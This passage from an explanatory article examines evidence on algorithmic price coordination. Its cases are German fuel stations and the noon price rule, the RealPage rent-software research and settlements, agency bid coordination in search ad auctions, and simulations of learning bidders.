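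The result also depends on firms choosing to adopt pricing software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants in an experiment decide whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm, and found only limited evidence that algorithms promote collusion under those conditions. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, many people's reluctance to rely on a program. The German study suggests that there will be no increase in small markets if reluctant sellers keep pricing by hand. This protection would weaken as pricing software becomes normal.

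### How German authorities responded

German authorities have since intervened in the fuel market, but they are mainly suspicious of the wholesale trade. In February 2025, the Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025) raised concerns about price assessments, which are daily reference prices that two specialist firms compile from traders' reports. Many supply contracts use them to set the price. The authority warned that the assessments sometimes reveal so much about individual deals that competitors could tacitly settle on a higher price level. Shared information can therefore make collusion easier even without a pricing algorithm. About two weeks later, the Bundeskartellamt opened a proceeding on fuel wholesale, its first under a competition law power from 2023.

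At the pump, the authority was concerned about how often prices changed. Stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day by early 2024. *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a 2026 briefing by the Bundestag's research service, put the average at 22. Drivers found it harder to fill up while prices were low. Faster software may well have contributed to this, but the official complaint was about confusing prices rather than collusion between programs.

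The Bundesrat (2025), Germany's upper house, asked the government to consider a rule that Austria had introduced in 2011, which lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. Germany adopted the rule in March 2026, after a sharp rise in oil prices, and it took effect on 1 April. According to a Bundestag committee report, the same package shifts the burden of proof in wholesale cases, so suppliers have to justify their costs to the authority.

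The noon rule changes the repeated game between stations, but it isn't clear whether it makes high prices easier or harder to sustain. A station that cuts its price at one o'clock can't raise it again for 23 hours. If its rivals match the cut within minutes, it gains few customers and every station earns less until the next day, so the rule could discourage price cuts. The rule also lets all stations raise prices at the same moment, so none has to go first. But a station that starts too high at noon may lose customers all afternoon and have to cut its price. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, thought it unclear whether stations would have enough reason to lower prices in the afternoon, and mentioned an expert's proposal to move the time for increases to eight in the evening.

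In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Professor Tomaso Duso*, the chair of Germany's Monopolies Commission supported the rule but recommended first testing different times in different regions (Duso, 2026). Duso also wanted comparison sites to show only the cheapest stations, following the example of Austria's official site, which shows only the cheaper half. Stations that cut prices would then gain customers. The fuel industry association en2x (2026) objected that Austria's rule had reduced short-term price jumps but had not produced a lasting fall in average prices. The association has an obvious interest, but the first German results suggest the same.

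According to a government evaluation reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, stations were changing prices only six or seven times a day by June 2026, but fuel had probably not become cheaper. In September the motorists' club ADAC called for the rule to be abolished (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*). The ntv report *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) said the matter was before the German Bundesrat. Austria had meanwhile tightened its own rule. In March a government member told the Austrian Bundesrat (2026) that stations would be able to raise prices only three times a week.

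These results are weak evidence on whether software had been coordinating prices. Crude oil prices moved sharply in 2026 and a temporary fuel tax cut ended in the summer, so any difference between prices before and after April could have several causes. Regional trials like those Duso proposed would have been more informative, because stations in different regions would have faced the same oil price under different rules. If margins had fallen only where programs could no longer reverse their price cuts quickly, that would have been evidence about the mechanism.

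The wholesale investigation is moving slowly. In August 2026, a Düsseldorf court confirmed that two refineries must hand over information, but the authority did not promise quick results, according to the ntv report *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026).

In the United States, plaintiffs are suing Kalibrate, a major provider of fuel-pricing software. Business Report's *Why lower oil prices no longer guarantee cheaper gasoline at the pump* (July 2026) describes their allegation that its platform enables petrol stations to coordinate prices. The allegations are unproven and the cases could take years. But a court can order a vendor to disclose its client list and code, which could reveal two things missing from Germany's price records, whether neighbouring stations shared a program and what that program did with their data.

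## Did shared software make US landlords set rents as one?

Researchers know which US landlords used which pricing program, although nobody outside the industry knows this about German filling stations. They can therefore test whether landlords who shared a program priced their apartments like competitors or like a single owner. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) found that single-owner pricing fitted the rents better, and estimated that it cost renters about $25 a month per apartment. This would be hub-and-spoke coordination, in which landlords coordinate through a shared software vendor, rather than separate programs learning to collude. No court has decided whether the landlords coordinated in this way.

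### How the software turned data into rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that property managers use to take payments, log repairs and track vacancies. It also sells pricing software, which recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. Its main pricing product was YieldStar, followed in 2020 by AI Revenue Management. YieldStar's main competitor was Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017 but kept running as a separate system.

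RealPage has not published its method in detail, but Calder-Wang and Kim quote a company FAQ that describes two stages. The program first uses a building's own rents and vacancies to decide whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate the elasticity of demand, which determines the size of the change. An elasticity of 3 means raising the rent by 1% loses 3% of renters.

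It is unclear from the FAQ whether the program estimates elasticity for a single building or for all the buildings that use it. When all of them raise their rents, tenants have fewer places to go than when only one does, so the elasticity is lower and the most profitable rent is higher. A program that uses the group's elasticity therefore recommends what a single owner of all the buildings would charge, while one that uses a single building's elasticity finds the best rent for each client separately, as independent consultants would. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell which figure RealPage used because they had no access to the code.

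According to the US Justice Department's lawsuit, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management used non-public records from competitors' property management systems, while LRO needed less of this information.

Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommended rents. RealPage says its clients are free to change or ignore them. According to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, the Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed clients to switch on automatic acceptance and made refusal tedious by requiring managers to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. A landlord in a coordinated group can often gain by undercutting the others. If the allegations are accurate, the paperwork could have discouraged undercutting without the threat of a price war. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of coordination, because managers would also accept good independent advice.

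### Faster rent changes in both directions

Calder-Wang and Kim collected the adoption data by hand from an industry conference's archived lists of software users, vendors' press releases about new clients, and management companies' social media pages. They combined these data with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the managers of 25% of the buildings, containing 34% of the apartments, had adopted pricing software. The researchers' count of 2.42 million apartments is close to the 2.55 million they derived from RealPage's own disclosures, so they probably missed few users.

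Pricing software could affect rents by helping landlords react faster to changes in demand or by coordinating the rents they set. In a boom, either effect would lead landlords who use the software to charge more than other landlords and leave more apartments empty. In a recession, software that reacts faster would cut rents to fill apartments, while software that coordinates would still keep its users' rents above other landlords'. Faster reactions are therefore easier to detect in a recession.

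In 2009, adopters charged about 4% less than non-adopters with similar buildings in the same city. By 2015, they charged almost 3% more. Calder-Wang and Kim call the recession result strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive. The rents support this, but the occupancy figures are less convincing. In the main estimate, adopters' occupancy in 2009 was 0.4 percentage points higher than non-adopters', well within the margin of error. In an estimate that used an instrument for adoption, it was slightly lower.

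The researchers then compared adopters with each other across small neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. In a boom, landlords who are slow to adjust rents charge too little and fill their buildings. As more of them adopt software that adjusts rents faster, fewer cheap apartments remain, so existing adopters can raise their rents and still fill more apartments. In a recession, existing adopters' rents and occupancy should both fall as adoption spreads. If the software instead coordinates its users, rents should rise and occupancy should fall.

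The estimates imply that a YieldStar building in a neighbourhood where every apartment used YieldStar would charge about 4% more than if almost none did, and its occupancy would be 4 percentage points lower. For LRO, rent would be about 7% higher and occupancy about 5.6 points lower. The number of neighbours using the other program made no clear difference.

Growing demand probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have filled apartments. Rising costs could explain it, since landlords with higher costs charge more and lose tenants. The rent result is also less robust for YieldStar. When Calder-Wang and Kim compared only buildings in the same part of a city, the rent increase halved and was no longer statistically significant, although the fall in occupancy remained.

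### The conduct test

To deal with the problem of unknown costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test, which compares two explanations of how firms set prices. They applied it to ten cities, in four steps:

1. They estimated how renters choose between apartments, using rents, occupancy and census data on who lives in what kind of housing. This shows how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent, and where those tenants would go.
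2. They calculated the margin each landlord would charge to maximise its own profit, and the higher margin it would charge to maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same program.
3. They subtracted each of these margins from the actual rent to find the cost that each explanation implies.
4. They checked which set of implied costs behaved more like real costs.

The last step relies on events that should change margins but not costs. Suppose a new building opens next door to an old one, and both use YieldStar. If the landlords price independently, competition should lower the old building's margin, say by $40. If they price jointly, the margin should barely change. If the old building's rent stays the same, independent pricing can explain it only if costs happened to rise by $40 when the new building opened. One such coincidence is weak evidence of joint pricing, but many of them across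 thousands of apartments would be strong evidence.

The test gives one number for each program, and a value above 1.96 favours joint pricing at the usual level of statistical significance. For 2009 to 2017, the values are 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for YieldStar in the paper's text, but 2.21 and 2.82 in its table of results. A stricter version of the test, which treats all buildings under the same management company as one firm, gives 2.14 and 2.21. All six values favour joint pricing, but not overwhelmingly.

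The same test found no clear evidence that YieldStar users coordinated with LRO users. The value was 0.46 for full coordination, though it reached 1.92 for a weak form in which each group gave the other's profits a tenth of the weight of its own. This makes the main result more convincing, because large professional managers used both programs. If the test were only detecting how such managers behave, it should also have found coordination between the two groups. This result also means the US rental market provides no good evidence of separate pricing programs learning to collude with each other.

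A conduct test only ranks the explanations it compares, so it could favour joint pricing just because the model of independent pricing is even less accurate. The test also can't show how joint pricing came about. In slides presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, Calder-Wang and Kim warn that the findings are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". They suggest in the paper that a positive result could justify an investigation or serve as a plus factor in court. Harrington has proposed a separate test of whether firms agreed to adopt a vendor's software.

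### Why one study gives both $25 and $53

The paper, dated 18 February 2026, puts the added margin at $25 per apartment a month, while the slides from six days later put it at $53. Both figures are in the paper's final table. The lower figure, $24.90 for 2019, assumes that YieldStar users priced jointly with each other and that LRO users did the same as a separate group. The higher figure, $53.10, assumes that all of RealPage's clients priced jointly after it bought LRO.

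The lower figure has better support. RealPage says neither system had access to the other's database. For the combined group in 2018 and 2019, the conduct test gave 1.48 for full joint pricing, which is not statistically significant. Weaker forms of coordination passed the test. The $53 figure is therefore an estimate of what full integration could have cost renters.

Both figures are differences between the margins that two models predict, not observed rent increases, so they give the cost of coordination if coordination took place. The $25 figure is about 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities. Calder-Wang and Kim apply the $25 to 4.2 million apartments nationwide, which gives about $105 million a month, or about $1.25 billion a year, not the $1.5 billion in the paper.

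The national total could be too high or too low. The researchers added Seattle and Charlotte to their sample because both had heavy software use and continuing lawsuits, so the average may be too high for the country as a whole. But the calculation leaves out landlords without the software, who could raise their own rents when adopters raised theirs.

### What coordination would be worth

In 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers produced a higher estimate of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for apartments using RealPage's software. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* sets out the method, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

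It takes two elasticities from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. A single building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 4.79% of its tenants, but if every apartment building raised its rent by 1%, together they would lose only 1.93%. For landlords who share a program, the Council draws a straight line between the two figures according to the program's market share. If the program covers 30% of apartments, their elasticity as a group is

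4.79 − 0.3 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 3.93.

A landlord who faces elasticity ε makes the most profit at a rent of cost × ε/(ε − 1). Suppose an apartment costs $1,200 a month to supply. Independent landlords face an elasticity of 4.79, so they charge 1,200 × 4.79/3.79, or about $1,517. Coordinated landlords face an elasticity of 3.93, so they charge 1,200 × 3.93/2.93, or about $1,610. Coordination raises the rent by about $93, or 6%. The average increase nationally is lower because most cities have a smaller share of apartments on the software.

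The Council assumed that coordination occurred and used this method to estimate its cost. It cited Calder-Wang and Kim's test as support for that assumption, so the $70 estimate is not independent evidence of coordination. The Council also noted that the cost should not be attributed to algorithms if landlords would have coordinated without the software.

The result is sensitive to the elasticities. In their 2026 paper, Calder-Wang and Kim revised them to 3.26 and 1.30, which would raise the increase in the example from 6% to 11%. But their full model gives an increase of only 1.4%.

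The straight line is probably the main reason for the gap. If a program covers 30% of apartments, the line implies that about 18 of every 100 tenants who leave a building because of a rent increase move to another building using the same program. In the 2026 model, 79 of every 100 leave the professionally managed buildings in the data, for example to rent a house from a small landlord. Only 21 move to another building in the data, and many of those buildings use a different program or none. Landlords who share a program therefore recover few of each other's lost tenants, and gain less from coordinating than the Council's method suggests.

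### Could something else explain the rents?

Sharing information can change prices without collusion. A landlord who learns that the neighbouring buildings are full can safely charge more, and one who learns that they are half empty will charge less. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from collusion in the same rental market. Their method finds the range of costs that could explain the observed rents under any arrangement for sharing information, provided landlords don't punish each other for past prices. If no plausible cost could explain the rents, that would be evidence of collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim are two of the paper's four authors, so they apparently don't regard their conduct test as conclusive.

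The evidence counts against pooled private data as the whole explanation for the higher rents, whether the data helped landlords collude or just forecast. LRO needed less of this data than YieldStar, so if the data were responsible, the effect should be clearest among YieldStar users. But the neighbourhood pattern was at least as strong for LRO, and the conduct test favoured joint pricing for both programs.

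Another possibility is that the programs underestimated how sensitive tenants are to rent, because they didn't account for competitors' increases. The same mistake could keep Ana's and Ben's kettles expensive. Calder-Wang and Kim list it among several ways coordinated rents could arise. The code would contain no instruction to maximise joint profit, but it would still recommend rents to clients that are close to what a single owner would charge.

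Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that apartment landlords have little to gain from coordinating. A full building cannot take a competitor's tenants, and average US occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, so landlords are already protected from much of the competition that coordination would remove. This may explain why the estimated effect is only about 1.4%, when typical cartels raise prices by more than 10%. The $25 estimate could also be too high, because Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model lets tenants move to whichever building they prefer, even if it is full.

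But landlords may still have taken a small gain, especially if they only had to click "accept" to get it. Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts and shared occupancy data should lower rents and fill apartments. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, however, landlords who adopted the software charged more than other landlords from 2013 onwards and left more apartments empty. Doane and colleagues base their claims on a theoretical model and computer simulations, and two of them have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

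RealPage's purchase of LRO looks like an ideal test of coordination because it brought two pricing programs under one owner without merging any landlords. A resulting rise in rents would have been hard to explain except by coordination through the software. A student project at the UC Berkeley School of Information compared rents in six cities where RealPage had a large market share with a forecast based on cities where its share was small. After the purchase, rents were higher than forecast in Phoenix, lower in Atlanta and Dallas, and about the same in the other three. The students also found that RealPage's clients charged more per square foot than similar landlords, but this could reflect better pricing or better buildings.

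Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the purchase had no significant effect on rents or occupancy across 666 local markets. But RealPage kept the two programs separate, so rents should not have changed whether or not each program was coordinating its own users. The finding is therefore almost no evidence either way. It would have been good evidence against coordination if RealPage had merged the programs.

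### Settlements without findings

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. In November 2025 it announced a settlement that ends "anticompetitive practices to align pricing among competing landlords", according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public information when it recommends rents, remove features that limit rent cuts, and stop holding discussions based on non-public data at user meetings. Doane and colleagues add that RealPage may use only data at least twelve months old and may not model areas smaller than a state. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's case page for *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*.

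These terms show how the Justice Department thought the coordination worked, but they don't establish that the department was right. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) involved no trial, no ruling on any fact and no admission by RealPage. The restrictions could still produce useful evidence. If pooled private data raised rents, margins should now fall most in neighbourhoods where many buildings used YieldStar. If they don't fall, something else probably kept rents high, or the software had little effect.

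The terms also suggest that any coordination was at least partly monitored. Managers chose the software, supplied their data and attended user meetings with their competitors. But many may not have known whether the recommended rents were best for their own building or for RealPage's clients as a group.

Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Citing a 15 October filing, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved the settlements. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

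The size of the fund is poor evidence of the harm. It equals about three and a half months of the nationwide cost that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, but covers seven years of rent. The landlords might have paid this much to avoid an expensive trial even if they expected to win. The renters might have accepted it even if their losses were far larger, because they could have lost and received nothing.

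Other cases have also led to settlements. Law360 reported that LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. It also reported that the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a settlement that the federal government proposed in July 2026 with another large landlord, Willow Bridge.

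### The casino-hotel ruling

Courts have said more about what plaintiffs must allege. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, hotel guests accuse six Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through Rainmaker, a pricing program from Cendyn. Alston & Bird (2026) describe the alleged scheme as hub-and-spoke, in which the hotels supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy data that Rainmaker used to recommend rates. The guests say the hotels often followed the recommendations.

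On 29 July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed a lower court's dismissal of the case, holding that the guests had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement among the hotels. The judges thought the lower court had paid too little attention to the "complexity and novelty of dynamic pricing algorithms", according to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026).

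At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling is not evidence that the hotels coordinated. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) notes that the court did not decide how the software worked or whether it was unlawful.

Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible conflict between the two courts that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a case can proceed if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive non-public data, and fails otherwise.

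That rule is practical for lawyers because data sharing leaves records, but it fits the economics poorly. Pooled data can improve forecasts without coordinating prices, and LRO's users appeared to price jointly even though their program relied less on private data. If the Atlantic City case goes ahead, the guests can demand Cendyn's code and internal records, which could show whether the program calculated the best rate for each hotel separately or for all of them together.

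## What have online ad auctions shown about coordinated bidding?

Competing advertisers often bid through the same agency, much as competing landlords in US rental housing may have coordinated through a shared software vendor. Because advertisers are buyers, coordination between them lowers what the platform or publisher selling the ad space receives. In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) used a search engine's private records to examine cases in which one agency bid for two advertisers, and they detected coordination in 55% of them. This coordination is also hub-and-spoke, since it runs through a shared agency. The evidence that separate bidding programs can coordinate on their own comes from simulations.

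### How the auctions work

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third seller, Cara, want to advertise to people who search for "kettle". A click is worth $4 to Ana, $3 to Ben and $1 to Cara, and the page has room for one ad.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A shop's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so each shop may as well bid what a click is worth to it. If a click is worth $4 to Ana's shop and $3 to Ben's, Ana wins and pays $3 a click. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bid of $4 would leave Ana no profit, so Ana tries to bid just over $3, enough to beat Ben. The search engine earns about the same, but Ana now has to guess what Ben will bid.

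Search engines usually sell several ad slots on a page through a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next bidder gets the second-best, and each pays the bid of the advertiser just below. (Search engines also adjust bids for ad quality, which this example ignores.) Suppose the top slot brings 10 clicks an hour and the second slot brings 5. Cara bids $1 and gets no slot. Ben, who values a click at $3, pays $1 a click for the second slot and makes 5 × ($3 − $1) = $10 an hour. He would make the same amount from the top slot at $2 a click, so he bids $2. Ana bids more than that and pays $2 a click for the top slot. The search engine earns $20 from Ana and $5 from Ben, or $25 an hour. Economists use bids calculated this way as the competitive benchmark.

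### When competitors share an agency

Now suppose Ana and Cara hire the same agency. Cara wasn't going to win a slot, so the agency can cut Cara's bid to zero at no cost. Ben then gets the second slot for free and makes $15 an hour. Ben would make as much in the top slot only if it cost $1.50 a click, so Ben lowers the bid to $1.50, and Ana pays that price. The search engine's revenue falls from $25 to $15 an hour. Half of the loss comes from Ben's lower bid, although Ben has nothing to do with the agency.

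In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2017) found theoretically that agency bidding reduces revenue more in generalised second-price auctions than in VCG auctions. Facebook uses the VCG format, which charges each advertiser for the value its ad displaces.

Advertisers bidding on the same keyword often share an agency network. In January 2017 data on popular Google searches, Decarolis and colleagues found that 41% of the keywords with at least one ad from an agency network had ads from several clients of the same network.

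### Detecting coordination from bids

An agency that wants to avoid attention can bid on a client's behalf as if the client valued clicks less than it does. In any single auction, such bids look competitive because an advertiser with that lower value would bid the same. Decarolis and colleagues therefore compared many auctions for the same keyword.

Their method infers advertisers' values per click from their bids. In the competitive example, Ben was willing to pay $20 for 10 clicks in the top slot when 5 clicks in the second slot cost $5. The 5 extra clicks were therefore worth $15 to Ben, or $3 each. The same calculation gives $1 per click for Cara. The test statistic is the value implied by the lower-ranked agency client's bid minus the value implied by the bid just below it. If Ben were that client, the statistic would be $2.

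Under competition, the statistic should be positive, because advertisers who value clicks more rank higher. If Ana and Ben shared an agency, the agency could cut Ben's bid to just above Cara's $1. Ben would keep the second slot, but his bid would imply that he values a click at only about $1, and the statistic would be close to zero. In larger auctions, an agency that cares less about looking competitive can bid even lower and make the statistic negative.

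A single value near zero is weak evidence of coordination, because Ben might value clicks only slightly more than Cara does. But search engines change their quality scores almost continuously, while advertisers' values probably change slowly. As the scores change, the statistic should stay positive if the advertisers are competing and keep returning to zero if an agency is coordinating their bids.

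The search engine supplied data from auctions for 71 popular keywords, held on 12 days around the end of 2010. For each keyword, a single agency represented exactly two advertisers. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the median of the statistic for each keyword. They classed a keyword as competitive if the whole interval was above zero, which was true of 32 keywords. The interval included zero for 36 keywords, which they classed as mild coordination, and was entirely negative for three. The last two groups make up the 55%.

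This rule counts an uncertain result as coordination. An interval can include zero because an agency is holding bids down, but also because the data are noisy or two advertisers have similar values. Only the three negative cases are clearly inconsistent with the competitive model.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often the test wrongly flags keywords without a shared agency, but the search engine provided no such keywords with which to measure that rate. The researchers instead used Yahoo auctions from 2008, when agency bidding was probably rare, and found a median slightly but clearly above zero. This supports the competitive model, but the median pools all the keywords, so it doesn't give an error rate for individual ones. When the researchers used the Yahoo median as the dividing line instead of zero, the share classed as coordinated rose to 70%.

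To estimate the lost revenue, Decarolis and colleagues calculated what advertisers would have paid if they had all bid independently, which requires knowing their true values. They could infer these for most independent advertisers, but from a coordinating agency's bid they could tell only that the client's value lies between those of the client's neighbours in the ranking. They assumed the highest value in that range, which gives the largest possible loss. Across the 36 keywords with mild coordination, this loss was 7.9% of the revenue actually collected. The range of 5.3% to 10.4% in the paper's abstract is the margin of error around this maximum, so the real loss could be much smaller, or even zero.

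About three quarters of the estimated loss came from lower payments by independent advertisers. The researchers attribute this to independents lowering their own bids, as Ben did. But an independent ranked just above an agency client also pays less when the client's bid falls, even if the independent's own bid stays the same, so the three-quarters figure doesn't measure how much of the loss was caused by independents lowering their bids.

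### What happened when agencies merged

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) uses data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to study what happens when fewer agencies control the bidding. Seven large networks own most major US marketing agencies and run much of the agencies' bidding centrally.

Simply comparing markets could mislead, because a product that suddenly becomes popular might attract both higher bids and more clients for the agency that specialises in it. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore studied 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks between 2014 and 2017. An acquisition increases concentration most in markets where both firms already had many clients, and a network is unlikely to buy a whole agency because of ad prices in one small market.

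In the affected markets, the standard concentration index rose by an average of 245 points, about as much as if two agencies with 11% of the market each had merged. The researchers estimate that this increase reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. They attribute the fall to cheaper clicks, but their estimate for the price per click implies a drop of only about 3%. Their estimates of the changes in the numbers of searches and keywords were also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lower prices may therefore explain only part of the fall in revenue.

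An agency network could also make clicks cheaper in ways other than coordinated bidding. Industry experts told the researchers that large networks pool data to improve their clients' quality scores, which automatically lowers the price. Networks can also move spending to other platforms or keep clients out of each other's auctions. After acquisitions, advertisers did bid less often on rivals' brand names. An agency could also alternate two clients' ads by postcode and 15-minute period, so that they reached the same audience without competing.

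This coordination doesn't require programs that learn to coordinate on their own, because the agency knows which advertisers it represents, controls their bids and has a reason to save them money. Decarolis and Rovigatti report that the scientist who developed one of the earliest automated bidding systems, at the agency iProspect, was also lead author of a 2005 paper proposing an algorithm to coordinate bidders in search auctions. They consider such strategies generally legal because an agency is an independent firm that acts unilaterally. The strategies could be illegal if advertisers had agreed to hire the same agency in order to coordinate.

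### Separate programs in simulated auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated auctions without an intermediary. Two separate Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, bid for an item worth $1 to each, choosing bids from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5 cents. The only feedback they received was their own profit, and the only record they kept of past auctions was an estimate of what each bid was worth. After up to a million auctions, the average price was 95 cents in second-price auctions but only 24 cents in first-price auctions, where competing bidders should have paid 90 or 95 cents.

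The difference arises after one program tries a higher bid. Suppose both bid 20 cents in a first-price auction for an item worth $1 to each. Each wins half the time and earns 40 cents on average. One program then tries 25 cents, wins every time and earns 75 cents. A bid of 80 cents would also win but would earn only 20 cents, so the program learns to stay just above its rival. The rival now earns nothing and tries other bids until the two match again, perhaps at 30 cents. Each then earns 35 cents on average, which is less than the 40 cents it recorded when bidding 20, so both gradually lower their bids again.

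In a second-price auction, a program facing a 20-cent bid pays 20 cents whether it bids 25 or 95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid towards its rival's. When the rival starts searching for a bid that wins, the two programs' bids tend to converge at a higher level, and bids rise to the top of the range. When Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by making the programs favour low bids as they explored, second-price auctions tended to produce low bids too.

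These programs did not base their bids on what had happened in earlier auctions, so the threat of retaliation could not have kept bids low. A bidder that always stayed one step above its rival would also have earned more. The low bids therefore resemble the spurious collusion in the pricing simulations, which better software would tend to eliminate.

Rawat (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, randomly varied the conditions across three sets of 500 trials. First-price auctions still brought in less revenue when bidders' values varied and when bidders used simpler "bandit" algorithms, which estimate the average payoff of each option. Fewer bidders made this shortfall worse, while a high reserve price (the minimum the seller will accept) could offset it.

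*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, reports different results from simulations of several widely used learning algorithms, including cases where different algorithms competed. Their bids moved towards the level predicted under competition, with no systematic tendency to stay low. Whether learning programs bid low in first-price auctions therefore depends on the algorithm and the market.

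### How much should platforms reveal?

When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the programs the lowest bid that would have won, and the programs used it to update their profit estimates for every possible bid, first-price auctions became almost fully competitive. If both programs bid 30 cents, each now learned that 20 cents would have lost. Their estimates for 20 cents, which earlier profits had raised, therefore fell, and the bids no longer drifted back down. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price. The timing fits the simulations, but it doesn't show that Google's auctions had a collusion problem or that the information solved one.

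Giving bidders more information could also lower revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs able to remember recent bids might use that information to monitor each other and take turns winning. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated generalised second-price auctions between unequal Q-learning bidders and found that revenue was substantially higher when bidders had less detailed information about rival bids. The two studies used different auction formats and bidders, so neither gives platforms a general rule.

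### Why real bids rarely settle the matter

Studies of real ad auctions can't directly observe what a click is worth to each bidder, just as studies of rents and petrol can't directly observe costs. If Ben bids $1 for a click, an outsider can't tell whether he is holding back or expects little from the ad. Researchers have to estimate the click's value to Ben using a model of how he bids, and if the model is wrong, an honest low bid can look like coordination. Most auction data are also private, as Rawat notes.

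Advertisers may not be trying to maximise profit. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* points out that many give an agent a fixed budget and judge it by return on investment, or profit per dollar spent. Suppose a click is worth $1, and a bid of 50 cents wins half the time while a bid of 25 cents wins a quarter of the time. In a first-price auction, the higher bid earns an average profit of 25 cents per auction, against about 19 cents for the lower bid. But the lower bid returns $3 of profit for every dollar spent, against $1 for the higher bid. If lost auctions count as zero return, the lower bid still averages 75%, against 50%. A bidder with this goal would bid low without coordinating with anyone, so a fall in revenue after a switch to first-price auctions is weak evidence of collusion.

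No study yet appears to show separate, autonomous bidding programs colluding in a live auction. One of the closest, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), looks at electricity. It matched large batteries in Australia's power market to the firms whose software bids for them, and combined this with public bids recorded every five minutes. The basic patterns fit software that responds well to market conditions, but they could not rule out coordination, so the study adds a structural test. Even a positive result would concern batteries that share a software provider, much as advertisers can share an ad agency.

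Simulated markets are easier to interpret because researchers can interfere with the bidders. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes three simulated outcomes that all had prices above the competitive level and could not have been told apart by price alone. Two showed behaviour consistent with tacit collusion, although market power created by the power grid also contributed. In the third, the bidders did not punish deviations, and market power was the more plausible explanation.

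### When lower bids help shoppers

Low ad bids reduce the platform's revenue, but they may benefit its customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose Q-learning programs chose both a product's price and a bid for the sponsored position. Sellers usually gain from coordinating on higher prices, but they also gain from coordinating on lower bids because advertising is a cost. When many shoppers looked only at the top of the page, the saving on ads had the stronger effect. The programs settled on low bids, and prices ended up below the competitive level.

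The platform could also gain, because lower prices increased sales and therefore its commissions. Raising the reserve price for ads did not help the platform, because it pushed the programs towards even lower bids. Raising the commission rate recovered some of the lost revenue.

Zhao and Berman then looked for the same pattern in Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search keywords and 2 million products. Prices were lower where searching seemed to take shoppers a lot of effort and sellers seemed to use more pricing algorithms. This fits the simulation, but Zhao and Berman inferred the use of algorithms from how sellers' prices moved together. A pattern in prices also doesn't show that the sellers coordinated their ad bids. The simulation uses a first-price auction, while Amazon uses a generalised second-price one. Zhao and Berman don't expect the difference to be crucial, but in Banchio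 and Skrzypacz's simulations, whether bids stayed low depended on whether the auction used first-price or second-price rules.

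## Do language-model agents fix prices without being told to?

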